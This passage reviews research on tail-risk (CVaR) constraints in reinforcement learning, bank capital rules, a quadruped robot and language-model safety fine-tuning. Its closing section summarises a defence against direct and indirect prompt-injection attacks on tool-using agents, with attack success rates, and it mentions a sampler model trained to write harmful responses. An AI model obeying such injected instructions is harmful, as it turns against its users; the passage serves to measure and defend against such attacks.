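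With λ = 3 and a limit of 5, an action with an optimistic CVaR of 4 gets a cost weight of 2, and one with a CVaR of 20 gets a weight of 18. The agent therefore explores freely where this estimate is low and cautiously elsewhere. The shifts shrink to zero by the end of training.

When the chance of a guard was 15%, ORAC found the long route in all ten runs and WCSAC found it in six. When the chance was 10%, ORAC found it in eight of ten runs and WCSAC in three. McCarthy and colleagues had helped both by placing a small bonus in a corner of the maze to encourage agents to try the long route.

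They also tested both algorithms on two navigation tasks and on the control of a building's heating and battery during power cuts:

| Task | ε | CVaR limit | CVaR, WCSAC | CVaR, ORAC | Reward, WCSAC | Reward, ORAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 50% | 10 | 8.7 | 8.9 | 33.8 | 34.2 |
| Reach a goal | 25% | 10 | 10.6 | 10.0 | 32.1 | 32.8 |
| Press a button | 50% | 10 | 11.9 | 9.6 | 14.2 | 13.9 |
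| Press a button | 25% | 10 | 11.4 | 12.7 | 10.1 | 11.2 |
| Building energy | 5% | 720 | 700 | 703 | −1,418 | −1,299 |

In the navigation tasks, the two algorithms differ by less than the reported spread across seeds. The result is clearer in the building task, where both agents met the limit and ORAC earned more reward.

A third agent, with a limit on mean cost, exceeded that limit every time. Its mean cost was 15.5 and 19.7 on the navigation tasks, where the limit was 10, and 773 on the building task, where the limit was 720. Its high tail costs are thus partly a failure of training and cannot count fully as evidence against mean limits.

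### Five methods at a 2% threshold

Tangri and Calliess ran the most demanding comparison, with a violation threshold of 2% and 30 seeds per method. Besides EcoAnt and PointGoal, with cost limits of 150 and 100, they used IcyLake, a small grid with icy tiles and a cost limit of 5.5. They compared Canary with CVaR-CPO, a version of CPPO that limits cost, and CPO with a limit on the violation probability itself. The figures are averages over the second half of training, and a seed counts as safe if its average violation rate is at most 2%.

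| Task | Method | Episodes over the limit | Safe seeds | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt | Canary | 0.2% | 100% | 81 |
| | CVaR-CPO | 3.8% | 0% | 123 |
| | CPPO | 4.8% | 3% | 48 |
| | CPO | 3.0% | 0% | 203 |
| PointGoal | Canary | 1.1% | 87% | 4.0 |
| | CVaR-CPO | 1.5% | 87% | 6.4 |
| | CPPO | 4.5% | 47% | 7.3 |
| | CPO | 6.0% | 0% | 12.1 |
| IcyLake | Canary | 1.6% | 87% | 0.67 |
| | CVaR-CPO | 2.0% | 53% | 0.93 |
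| | CPPO | 35.4% | 0% | 1.0 |
| | CPO | 4.1% | 7% | 0.96 |

Canary had the lowest violation rate on every task, but its reward was lower. On EcoAnt it earned 81, against 123 for CVaR-CPO. Every constrained method there earned less than half as much as an unconstrained agent, which earned 1,321 but exceeded the limit in 69% of episodes. On PointGoal, CVaR-CPO had the same share of safe seeds as Canary and a higher average reward, but rewards varied too much between seeds to show which method was better.

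Some runs were also much worse than the averages suggest. On IcyLake, Canary's violation rate averaged 1.6% over 30 seeds, with a standard error of 0.7 percentage points. A standard error that large means at least one seed must have exceeded the limit in about 9% of episodes or more.

Meeting a CVaR limit at ε = 0.02 guarantees a violation rate of at most 2%. CVaR-CPO's rate was 3.8%, so it failed to enforce its constraint, through errors in estimation, optimisation or both. The results therefore do not show that a CVaR limit is too weak for a 2% requirement. Data were scarce. Each EcoAnt update used 2,000 steps, so the average batch contained less than one episode from the worst 2% unless episodes were shorter than 40 steps.

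Canary also missed its constraint on EcoAnt and PointGoal, where every seed ended up violating the Cantelli condition. At 2%, the condition requires the limit to be at least 7 standard deviations above the mean, but the typical distances were 6.1 on EcoAnt and 5.0 on PointGoal. Most of these seeds still met the 2% threshold, because the inequality is so conservative that narrowly missing the condition leaves a wide margin. On IcyLake, 22 of 30 seeds satisfied the condition comfortably.

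Canary was also steadier on EcoAnt, where its violation rate fluctuated by 0.14 percentage points late in training, compared with 1.68 for CVaR-CPO. On IcyLake the two were almost equal, at 0.71 and 0.75. The comparison cannot separate the benefit of steadier estimates from that of a stricter constraint. One could separate them by giving CVaR-CPO a smaller ε or a lower cost limit until both methods had the same violation rate, and then comparing rewards.

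Tuning may also have affected the results. CVaR-CPO, Canary and CPO ran with default settings. Only CPPO had a search over settings, and it did not find settings that worked well. On IcyLake, all 12 combinations left violation rates between 32% and 37%, and raising λ to its maximum made no difference. On EcoAnt, a stronger response to violations helped up to a point, after which training became unstable and the reward collapsed.

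The table shows how often episodes violated the cost limit, but not by how much. An EcoAnt episode with a cost of 151 counts the same as one with a cost of 1,500. CVaR-CPO's violation rate of 1.5% on PointGoal meets the 2% requirement, but its CVaR could still be far above 100. A method designed to limit the severity of violations should be tested for that, but Tangri and Calliess did not report the CVaR of any policy.

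### Limits and violations during training

The studies differ too much for their scores to be compared directly:

| Study | Cost limit | Tail fraction | Seeds | How they measured safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McCarthy and colleagues, navigation | 10 per 400 steps | 50% and 25% | 10 | CVaR after training |
| McCarthy and colleagues, building | 720 per month | 5% | 10 | CVaR after training |
| Gao and colleagues | 25 per episode of up to 1,000 steps | extreme quantile | 6 | average cost during training |
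| Tangri and Calliess | 150, 100 and 5.5 per episode | 2% | 30 | violation rate late in training |

If each unsafe step costs 1, limits of 10 per 400 steps and 25 per 1,000 both allow one unsafe step in 40. Kim and colleagues used the same rate in their trials of the spectral method. An agent can take ten unsafe steps in every 400-step episode and still meet the limit. Trials with such limits test whether an agent can control frequent minor costs. Testing whether it can avoid a rare disaster would require a different cost function.

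The trials also use "violation" in different senses. Gao and colleagues report zero violations during training, but their curves show average cost and their theorem guarantees only that the mean stays within the limit, so individual episodes may have exceeded it. In the navigation tasks, the agents also began training above the limit.

Tangri and Calliess prove a bound on violations during training that covers each episode's mean cost and the Cantelli condition. For the mean, the possible excess over the limit is proportional to

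$$\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where δ is the size of the trust region. With δ = 0.01, as in their trials, and γ = 0.99, this factor is 1,400, which is too large to protect anyone. The trials used undiscounted costs, for which it is infinite. In a separate set of runs on IcyLake with a limit of 15, Canary's violation rate stayed near 35% for a while before it fell. McCarthy and colleagues likewise promise no safety during exploration and aim only for a policy that is safe once training ends.

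## Tail-risk limits in use: bank capital rules and a walking robot

Bank regulators use CVaR, which they call expected shortfall, in their capital rules. A bank must hold more capital when the expected shortfall of its trades rises, so a bank with a fixed amount of capital has to keep its expected shortfall within a limit. In robotics, researchers have trained a controller under a CVaR constraint and tested it on a real four-legged robot.

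### From 99% VaR to 97.5% expected shortfall

Rules from 1996 allowed a bank to base its capital for market risk (the risk that prices move against its trades) on the 99% VaR from its own model. According to the Financial Stability Institute's *Revised market risk framework* (2017), weaknesses in the rules left trading positions "materially undercapitalised" before the 2008 financial crisis.

The Basel Committee (2016), which sets international standards for bank capital, replaced VaR with expected shortfall measured under stressed market conditions. It expected the new measure to capture tail risk prudently and so keep banks adequately capitalised in a crisis. It also replaced the fixed 10-day horizon with ones that depend on how easily a bank can sell an asset.

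*An evaluation of the Basel III market risk proposals* (2013) noted that the confidence level would fall from 99% to 97.5% at the same time. For normally distributed losses, the two changes nearly cancel. The 99% VaR is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, and the 97.5% expected shortfall is 2.34. The new measure asks for noticeably more capital only when the tail is heavier:

| Loss distribution | VaR at α = 0.99 | CVaR at α = 0.975 | Increase |
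|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, in standard deviations above the mean | 2.33 | 2.34 | 0.5% |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 4.61 | 4.69 | 1.8% |
| Pareto, tail index 3, minimum 1 | 4.64 | 5.13 | 11% |
| Pareto, tail index 2, minimum 1 | 10.00 | 12.65 | 26% |

The gap is even wider for a loss too rare to affect VaR. A trade that loses 1,000 with probability 0.8%, and nothing otherwise, has a 99% VaR of 0 and a 97.5% expected shortfall of 320.

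### Where the rules stand in December 2026

The Basel standard took its final form in January 2019, and member countries originally agreed to apply it by 2022. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2026) lists Canada and Japan among those that have applied it. The EU has postponed its version to 1 January 2027. The UK plans to start with the standardised approach in 2027 and add internal models in 2028. The United States published a new proposal in March 2026. Schroeder (2026) reports in *Bowman* that the Federal Reserve's Michelle Bowman told Congress on 1 December that she expected a final vote by the end of the year.

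Few banks use the part of the standard that contains expected shortfall. That part applies to banks' internal models, and a bank can instead choose the standardised approach, in which the regulator prescribes the formula. The European Commission refers to "very limited adoption worldwide" of internal models. Wood (2026) reports in *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve* that BMO and UBS, which are already under the new rules, both chose the standardised approach. The European Banking Authority (EBA, 2026) has suspended its benchmarking of the new internal models until it is clear whether European banks will adopt them. Wilkes (2026) reported in November, in *FRTB revamp won't restore models to past glory, risk managers say*, that risk managers expect planned reforms to increase the use of internal models only slightly.

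The EU act of June 2026 would also let a bank cancel any increase in its capital requirement until the end of 2029. The bank would multiply the new requirement by the ratio of the old one to the new one. If the old rules require 80 and the new ones 100, the multiplier is 0.8 and the bank still holds 80, so the change of risk measure would not raise its capital. The European Parliament and the Council were still examining the act in August, according to the EBA.

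Banking therefore provides little evidence on whether a CVaR limit prevents disastrous losses. No control group of similar banks kept VaR while everything else stayed the same. The reform changed the stress calibration, the horizons and the definition of the trading book along with the risk measure, and banks choose whether to use internal models. The reform does show that regulators consider expected shortfall practical enough to require it daily from any bank that uses such a model.

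### Why backtests still count VaR exceedances

Capital under an internal model depends on expected shortfall, but the model is still tested with VaR. The Basel Committee requires a bank to compare its one-day 99% VaR with its actual and hypothetical daily results over the previous 12 months. The hypothetical result assumes that the bank's positions did not change during the day. An exception is a day on which either result is a loss larger than VaR.

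Five to nine exceptions in 250 trading days put the bank in an amber zone, where the supervisor raises its capital requirement. An accurate model averages 2.5 exceptions. If the days are independent, it has an 11% chance of five or more, while a model whose VaR is too low, so that losses exceed it on 2% of days, has a 56% chance. The Basel Committee therefore accepts that an accurate model can fall in the amber zone.

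The Basel Committee explains that the horizon is one day because a trading desk changes its positions so much over several days that the outcome no longer tests the original forecast. The choice of VaR is more controversial and "looks odd to some", according to *In-depth introduction*, a Risk.net article on expected shortfall.

Counting exceptions is practical, however, because if the model is accurate, the loss exceeds VaR with probability 1% every day, whatever the bank holds and however volatile the market is. A supervisor can therefore add up exceptions from very different days. Expected shortfall has no equivalent yes-or-no event to count. But counting VaR exceptions ignores their severity, so a model can pass even if losses beyond VaR are ten times as large as it predicts.

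### Elicitability

There is also a theoretical difference between the two measures. A statistic is elicitable if there is a score S(x, y), for a forecast x and an outcome y, whose average is lowest only when x is the true value of the statistic. For the mean, the squared error (x − y)² works. For VaR, one can use

$$S(x,y)=\varepsilon x+\max(y-x,0).$$

The score's average is ε times the Rockafellar–Uryasev function F(x), which is lowest at VaR. A supervisor can use such a score to rank two models by their average scores over a year, even though the true distribution changes every day.

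Gneiting (2011) proved in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* that expected shortfall (CVaR) is not elicitable, meaning that no score is always lowest on average for the correct forecast. The earlier example of mixing policies shows why. Two policies each had a CVaR of 50, but choosing between them with a fair coin gave a CVaR of 62.5. If such a score existed, a forecast of 50 would have the lowest average score under each policy. It would also have the lowest average score under the mixture, because any forecast's average score there is the mean of its averages under the two policies. But the correct forecast for the mixture is 62.5, so no such score can exist.

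Fissler and Ziegel (2016) found a way around this in *Higher Order Elicitability and Osband's Principle*. They proved that VaR and expected shortfall are jointly elicitable, meaning that a score can test a forecast of the pair. If CVaR is positive, one such score for a VaR forecast v and a CVaR forecast e > 0 is

$$S(v,e,y)=\log e+\frac{1}{e}\Big(v+\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\max(y-v,0)\Big).$$

The average score is log e + F(v)/e. For any e, it is lowest when v is VaR. F(v) then equals CVaR, so the average score becomes log e + CVaR/e, which is lowest when e is CVaR.

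Policy B has a 4% chance of a cost of 250. At α = 0.95, a forecast of its true VaR and CVaR, 0 and 200, has an average score of 6.30. A Gaussian model with the correct mean and variance would forecast 91 and 111, for an average score of 6.67. The score correctly ranks the Gaussian forecast as worse, but it does not establish whether either forecast is good enough.

### Sensitivity to a single observation

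Cont, Deguest and Scandolo (2010), in *Robustness and Sensitivity Analysis of Risk Measurement Procedures*, found that estimates of coherent risk measures are more sensitive to single data points than estimates of VaR. Suppose a sample contains 1,000 episodes and the worst one has a cost of 100. At ε = 0.05, the tail is the worst 50 episodes. If the worst cost were 10,100, the sampled CVaR would rise by 10,000/50 = 200, but VaR would not change.

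Whether this counts against CVaR depends on what produced the extreme value. If it came from a faulty sensor, VaR gives the better answer. If it came from a real accident, it may be the most important observation in the sample, and VaR does not reflect its size.

### Auditing a learned policy

A bank observes only one outcome for each day's forecast, but an auditor can freeze a learned policy, run it many times under the same conditions, and estimate CVaR directly from the worst episodes. CVaR's lack of elicitability therefore doesn't prevent the auditor from checking the policy as a whole. It matters more for a critic network that predicts a different tail for every state, because each prediction has few outcomes to check it against. With the joint score, the auditor can pool those predictions and compare two critics.

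Verifying a CVaR limit requires stronger assumptions than verifying a limit on failure probability. Suppose 299 independent test episodes all have a cost of 0. An auditor can then be 95% confident that at most 1% of episodes have any cost, which supports a 99% VaR of 0. But the auditor can't bound CVaR without also knowing the maximum possible cost. If that maximum is 1,000, CVaR at α = 0.95 is at most 0.01 × 1,000/0.05 = 200. Lowering the bound to 50 would require 1,197 episodes, all with a cost of 0.

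An audit should therefore include the number of violations and the size of each, along with the assumed maximum cost. The auditor should also investigate each extreme episode individually, because a single one can decide whether the policy passes, and deleting it as an outlier could hide the failure the limit is meant to control.

### A quadruped trained under a CVaR constraint

Zeng and Dixit (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, trained walking policies for the Unitree Go2, a commercial four-legged robot. Like CPPO, their algorithm maximises mean return while keeping the average of the worst returns above a floor. It is a variant of PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which clips each update to keep the policy from changing too much at once.

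Zeng and Dixit clip the tail penalty in the same way, so a few very bad episodes cannot cause a huge update. They also cut episodes short and use a critic to estimate the rest of the return, which suits simulators that run thousands of robots in parallel. Training 2,048 simulated robots on flat ground took about 15 minutes on one workstation.

As in CPPO, the floor moves during training. After each batch, the algorithm shifts it 30% of the way towards the current VaR of the return. The average of the worst returns is normally below that VaR, so once learning levels off, the policy cannot meet the constraint and λ rises to its preset maximum. From then on, the method behaves much like PPO with a fixed penalty on poor tail returns.

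They trained policies with tail fractions of 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 75%, plus an ordinary PPO policy, using ten random seeds for each. They then tested all of them in eight simulated environments that differed from the training environment:

| Change in the environment | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Drifting noise in velocity readings | ε = 0.05, nearly twice PPO's mean and CVaR |
| Delayed joint commands | ε = 0.05, nearly twice PPO's mean and CVaR |
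| Rough terrain | small ε |
| Random pushes | small ε |
| Varying friction | ε = 0.25 |
| Outdated observations | ε = 0.25 |
| Varying joint gain | PPO |
| 20-degree slope | PPO |

The near doubling occurred in two of the eight environments. Zeng and Dixit suggest that PPO won the last two because those environments are closest to the training conditions. That is hard to reconcile with the settings, since in training the ground was flat and the joint gain varied only between 22 and 27, compared with 10 to 50 in the test. The trials suggest that training for the tail protects against some disturbances, but they don't show how to predict which ones.

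### Results on the real robot

On the real robot, Zeng and Dixit compared PPO with the policies for ε = 0.05 and ε = 0.25 on flat ground, on a ramp, and on artificial grass with soft cones hidden underneath. A run on the grass succeeded if the robot stayed on its feet and followed commands for 80 seconds.

| Setting | Policy | Successful runs | Reward per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | ε = 0.05 | 100% | 1.05 |
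| | ε = 0.25 | 100% | 1.31 |
| | PPO | 100% | 1.35 |
| Ramp | ε = 0.05 | 55% | 0.95 |
| | ε = 0.25 | 70% | 1.32 |
| | PPO | 30% | 1.18 |
| Grass | ε = 0.05 | 85% | 1.01 |
| | ε = 0.25 | 60% | 1.14 |
| | PPO | 55% | 1.09 |

The policy with ε = 0.05 was the steadiest on the grass, but it walked cautiously, with short steps, and failed to climb the ramp in 30% of attempts. When commanded to walk at full speed on the ramp, it did not advance at all. PPO walked faster but often lost its balance when a foot hit something unexpected.

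Zeng and Dixit report 15 runs for each policy and setting, but success rates such as 70% and 30% are impossible with 15 runs. All the rates are consistent with 20 runs. If there were 20, and two policies were equally reliable, a gap as large as the one between 70% and 30% on the ramp would arise by chance about 3% of the time, and a gap as large as the one between 85% and 55% on the grass about 8% of the time. More runs on the same robot would narrow this uncertainty, but only tests on other robots and with separately trained policies could show whether the result generalises.

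### Choosing the risk level while walking

The best tail fraction depends on the terrain, which the designer may not know in advance. Zeng and Dixit therefore let the robot choose among the three policies with a multi-armed bandit, a method that tries several options and gradually favours the one that yields the most reward. The bandit ranks each policy by its average reward so far plus an uncertainty bonus that shrinks as the robot tries that policy more often.

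In seven trials per setting, the bandit settled within about two minutes on PPO for flat ground and ε = 0.25 for the ramp. On the grass, it split its choices almost evenly between those two policies and dropped ε = 0.05, the policy with the highest success rate. The constraint limited tail risk during training, but the bandit then chose by mean reward alone. Zeng and Dixit acknowledge that the bandit overlooks the risk of failure and so does not favour safer policies with lower rewards.

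A bandit that ranked policies by falls would need much more data. The robot would need roughly 40 runs with each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between failure rates of 15% and about 42% at the usual 5% significance level. At 80 seconds per run, that is almost an hour of walking per policy, and the less reliable policy would fail about 17 times.

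## Experiments on language models

A language model can write thousands of responses in the time a walking robot needs for a few test runs, so its rare failures are easier to sample. But it is harder to measure how bad each response is.

### A response as an episode

In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) treat text generation as a decision process. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), which is added to the text to form the new state. An episode starts with a prompt and ends when the response does. The reward is a single score for the whole response. Transitions are deterministic, so scores vary only because prompts differ and the policy picks tokens at random.

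The score usually comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare two responses to the same prompt, and a reward model learns scores r₁ and r₂ that predict their choices:

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{the rater prefers response 1})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}.$$

Reinforcement learning then raises the average score, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked raters separately which response was more helpful and which was more harmful. The raters agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference. Dai and colleagues used the helpfulness answers to train a reward model and the harm answers to train a cost model. They then trained Alpaca-7B in three rounds, using a Lagrange multiplier to maximise mean reward under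 a constraint on expected cost.

Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *BeaverTails*, found that the method shifted the distribution of cost-model scores downwards on prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a statistical guarantee that the trained model meets the limit, but the limit still applies to the mean cost.

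A limit on the mean cost is especially weak here because learned costs can be negative. Chaudhary and colleagues point out that very good responses can then offset harmful ones. If nine responses have a cost of −20 and one has a cost of 80, the mean is −10, which meets a limit of −10.

These scores pose a particular problem for a CVaR limit, because the limit depends on their scale, which nobody has calibrated against real harm. A cost gap of 2 between two responses means the odds are about 7 to 1 that a rater will call the higher-cost one more harmful, but it doesn't measure how much more damage that response would do.

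### Training on the worst responses

Chaudhary and colleagues maximise the CVaR of the reward, without a constraint. Their algorithm uses CeSoR's schedule, which gradually lowers the tail fraction from 1 to ε. Training starts from a model already fine-tuned on positive text, so it has good responses to learn from.

They tested it on completing film reviews positively and on continuing toxic text without toxicity. The scores below are averages for the most negative or toxic prompts, and higher is better:

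| Task | Model | Ordinary RLHF | Risk-averse RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | GPT-2 | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| Film reviews | GPT-J | −1.51 | −1.11 |
| Jigsaw comments | GPT-2 | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | GPT-2 | 2.56 | 2.83 |

The GPT-2 results are averages over three seeds. The gains on the two toxicity tasks are well outside the spread between seeds, but the gain on film reviews is not. The GPT-J result comes from a single run that covered only 70% of the training data.

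These scores are not CVaR, because they average all responses to the worst prompts. A model could score well by handling most hostile prompts well and a few terribly. The method also improved ordinary performance. On film reviews, the average score rose from 1.57 to 1.76 as the tail fraction fell from 40% to 20%, though fluency dropped slightly. Perhaps the model had more left to learn from the hard prompts.

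The algorithm picks the worst responses from a batch that covers many prompts, so it concentrates on hard prompts. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead computes CVaR separately for each prompt and averages the results. Suppose 90% of prompts always lead to a cost of 0 and the rest always lead to a cost of 100. At α = 0.9, the average of the per-prompt CVaRs is 10, but the CVaR over all responses is 100. The per-prompt version protects against the worst responses to each prompt but gives hard prompts no extra weight.

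Their model takes the tail fraction as an input, so a user can choose the level of caution after training. A second network predicts the threshold ν for each prompt and tail fraction, and both networks follow the gradient of the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula. They trained at tail fractions of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% and tested at the levels in between. On a task about avoiding harmful answers, the 70-million-parameter model Pythia-70M had these average safety scores in the tail, over five seeds:

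| Tail fraction in the test | One adjustable model | Separate model for each level | Model trained only at 10% | Model trained only at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8.54 | 8.58 | 8.48 | 5.57 |
| 40% | 8.71 | 8.73 | 8.68 | 6.62 |
| 60% | 9.08 | 9.10 | 9.06 | 7.55 |
| 80% | 9.19 | 9.21 | 9.14 | 8.74 |

The adjustable model and the model trained only at 10% both nearly match the separate models, so on this task a designer could train one cautious model and leave out the control. The control looks more useful on film reviews, where the adjustable model scored 0.90 at the 80% level and the cautious one scored 0.79, though scores there varied by about 0.2 between seeds.

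Liu and colleagues also had an independent language model, Gemma 4 31B, compare the answers. On the harm task, it chose the separately trained models' answers in 52% to 56% of cases. The researchers ran further tests on models with up to 8 billion parameters. They acknowledge that there is no accepted procedure for choosing the tail fraction. They warn that a user could set the control to make a model less cautious, and recommend restricting its range in high-stakes uses.

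### Requiring improvement over a reference model

In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues start by comparing whole cost distributions. A model's cost distribution is better than a reference model's under first-order stochastic dominance if every quantile is at least as low. Every spectral risk measure is then also at least as low, because it is a weighted average of those quantiles.

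Dominance is a strict requirement, and often neither of two models dominates the other. So they add up only the improvements, with a weight w(u) on each quantile:

$$I_w=\int_0^1 w(u)\,\max\big(\mathrm{VaR}_u(C_{\mathrm{ref}})-\mathrm{VaR}_u(C),\,0\big)\,du.$$

Training maximises reward subject to I_w ≥ κ. Let D_w be the same integral with the two models swapped, which adds up the quantiles that got worse. Then

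$$\rho_w(C_{\mathrm{ref}})-\rho_w(C)=I_w-D_w.$$

If no quantile gets worse, the spectral risk falls by at least κ. This guarantee applies to the mean when the quantiles are weighted equally, and to CVaR when they are given CVaR's weights.

However, the constraint does not limit D_w. For example, the reference could be the earlier policy A, which always costs 10, and the new model could be policy B, which costs 250 with probability 0.04 and nothing otherwise. With equal weights, I_w is 0.96 × 10 = 9.6, so B passes if κ is 9, even though CVaR at α = 0.95 has risen from 10 to 200. With CVaR weights, I_w is 2 and B fails. But even with these weights, a model can pass with a higher CVaR than the reference. If the reference costs 100 throughout the tail, a model that costs 0 in three-fifths of the tail and 300 in the rest has an I_w of 60 and a CVaR of 120. Chittepu and colleagues expect D_w to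 shrink towards zero during training, but their theorem does not guarantee this.

The published gradient formula also gives extreme quantiles too little influence on the update. The exact derivative of a quantile divides by the probability density at that quantile, which is usually low in the tail, and the formula omits this division.

They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, using reward and cost models built from the BeaverTails data. The reference model had a mean cost of about 0, so they set κ to 10 and gave Safe RLHF a mean limit of −10. The CVaR and VaR versions used α = 0.9. They also compared responses on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts that played no part in training, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge:

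| Model | Safe responses | HarmBench against Safe RLHF: wins / ties / losses |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 55% | |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | |
| Equal weights | 92% | 38.0% / 22.2% / 39.8% |
| VaR weights | 88% | 39.6% / 28.6% / 31.8% |
| CVaR weights | 97% | 28.6% / 46.5% / 24.9% |
| Linear weights | 94% | 34.2% / 37.0% / 28.9% |
| Wang weights | 96% | 24.7% / 49.7% / 25.5% |
| Power weights | 96% | 30.4% / 48.9% / 20.7% |
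| Exponential weights | 96% | 28.0% / 52.2% / 19.9% |

Most of the gain over the starting model comes from having any cost constraint. The CVaR version had a lower CVaR but a higher mean cost than Safe RLHF, as one would expect from a tail constraint. Both differences were larger than the spread across the three seeds. The CVaR version also won less often on helpfulness.

The comparison with Safe RLHF does not isolate the effect of the tail weights, because the two methods use different training algorithms and their limits may not be equally strict. A tighter mean limit might also have raised the share of safe responses. Comparing the CVaR version with the equal-weights version is a better test, because only the weights differ. The share of safe responses was 97% with the CVaR weights and 92% with equal weights, where the standard deviation across seeds was 5 points.

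The middle column uses the same cost model that guided training. Reinforcement learning favours responses that the cost model scores low, including harmful ones it scores low by mistake, and this test would count those as safe. HarmBench avoids this problem by using a separate judge, and its results are weaker. The CVaR version's lead of 28.6% to 24.9% is smaller than the standard deviation of either figure. The power version has the clearest lead, at 30.4% to 20.7%, with standard deviations below 3 points. These figures are pairwise preferences, so they don't measure how severe the worst responses are.

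### Learning to produce bad responses

As a model improves, it produces fewer bad responses and has fewer to learn from. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, therefore train a second model, the sampler, to produce them on purpose. Its target distribution is

$$q(y\mid x)\propto\pi(y\mid x)\,e^{-k\,r(x,y)},$$

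where x is the prompt, y is the response and k sets how strongly low rewards attract the sampler. Suppose one response in 10,000 has a reward of −5 and the rest have a reward of 3. At k = 1, the bad response makes up 23% of the target distribution.

Both models learn at the same time. The main model gets an ordinary reinforcement learning update from its own responses, plus an update that lowers the probability of the sampler's bad responses. Importance weights correct for the difference between the sampler and its target. This sampler needs only a reward model, whereas CeSoR's needs conditions that the designer can adjust. The method sets no limit on CVaR, and a fixed coefficient determines how strongly it suppresses bad responses.

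In a toy test, a small model completed one prompt with at most two tokens, so Zhao and colleagues could calculate the exact probability of an offensive word. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered this probability quickly at first, then only slightly. The new method kept lowering it, with almost the same average reward.

They then trained a model with 135 million parameters to write up to 20 tokens and one with a billion parameters to write up to 100. For the same total number of samples, the method gave a better trade-off between average reward and the frequency of very low-reward responses. Models trained with it also appeared to resist an automated attack better, although that test covered only ten prompts. The advantage depends on training nearly to convergence. When the models still had much to learn, ordinary methods with twice as many updates did far better.

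Zhao and colleagues motivate their work with failures that occur once in a million responses. In their larger test, they drew 50,000 responses from each trained model. Even if none had been bad, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be about 60 in a million. The sampler is a hazard at larger scale, since it learns to write harmful text and someone could steal or leak it.

### Filtering responses with a statistical guarantee

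Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, leave the model unchanged and filter its output. An automatic scorer rates each response for harm, and the system keeps sampling until a response scores below a cutoff. Human ratings determine the cutoff:

1. Draw a set of prompts, generate several responses to each, and have people rate them all.
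2. For each possible cutoff, keep the responses that the scorer rates below it, and record the worst human rating among them for each prompt. If none remain, the system declines to answer and the rating is 0.
3. Estimate the CVaR of these worst ratings across prompts and add a margin for sampling error.
4. Choose the highest cutoff for which this upper bound, and the bound at every lower cutoff, is at most β.

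The CVaR of the human ratings is then at most β with a chosen confidence, such as 95%. The guarantee assumes that new prompts come from the same distribution as the calibration prompts and that ratings are bounded. In the main version, it holds only in the limit of many prompts.

The automatic scorer does not have to be accurate, but a poor one makes the system slower because the cutoff has to be lower and fewer responses pass. The expected number of samples per prompt is the average, over prompts, of 1 divided by the probability that a response passes. If half of responses pass for 98% of prompts, but only one in 100 passes for the other 2%, the average is about 4 samples per prompt, and that 2% accounts for about half of all samples.

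Two other versions have guarantees at any sample size, but they are more conservative. One uses a confidence band around the whole distribution of ratings. With 6,000 prompts and 95% confidence, the band extends 1.75 percentage points in each direction. For a 1% tail, this makes the upper bound on CVaR equal to the highest possible rating, whatever the data. The bound can be lower only with more than 18,000 prompts.

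The trial used 10,000 prompts, with 40 responses to each from Llama 2 7B, and set aside 6,000 of the prompts for calibration. All three versions kept CVaR within the target on the remaining prompts, for tail fractions of 50%, 25% and 10%. Even the smallest tail contained 600 calibration prompts. An existing toxicity classifier took the place of human raters, and a version of it retrained on biased data served as the automatic scorer. The trial confirms that the calibration works when its assumptions hold, but not that it works with human raters.

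An attacker can break the main assumption by choosing unusual prompts. *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) removes this assumption with an online method for data that drift or that an adversary selects. Over a long run, the CVaR of the outcomes approaches the target. The guarantee covers the whole record of outcomes, so it cannot rule out a severe failure at any particular moment.

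### Agents that act in several steps

All of these trials score single responses, but an agent that calls tools can do harm through a sequence of steps that each look acceptable. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives the whole task one risk budget. Rules and a language model assign a cost to every step, and the agent's state includes the total cost so far. Before each step, the system samples several possible outcomes, computes a spectral risk measure of their costs, and compares it with the remaining budget.

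They tested this with larger models than the other studies, although both date from 2024. In a direct attack, the malicious instruction is in the user's prompt. In an indirect attack, it is in material that the agent reads. The table shows how often attacks succeeded:

| Model | Attack | No defence | Best alternative defence | Risk budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | direct | 87.8% | 71.3% | 43.5% |
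| Llama 3 70B | indirect | 45.5% | 34.5% | 14.0% |
| Qwen2 72B | direct | 94.5% | 56.2% | 48.4% |
| Qwen2 72B | indirect | 23.8% | 17.5% | 17.1% |

The gains are large for Llama 3 and small for Qwen2 under indirect attack. Llama 3 also completed slightly more tasks without an attack (58.3% compared with 55.5%). But attacks that succeed 14% to 48% of the time are not rare events, and the success rate does not measure how much damage they do.

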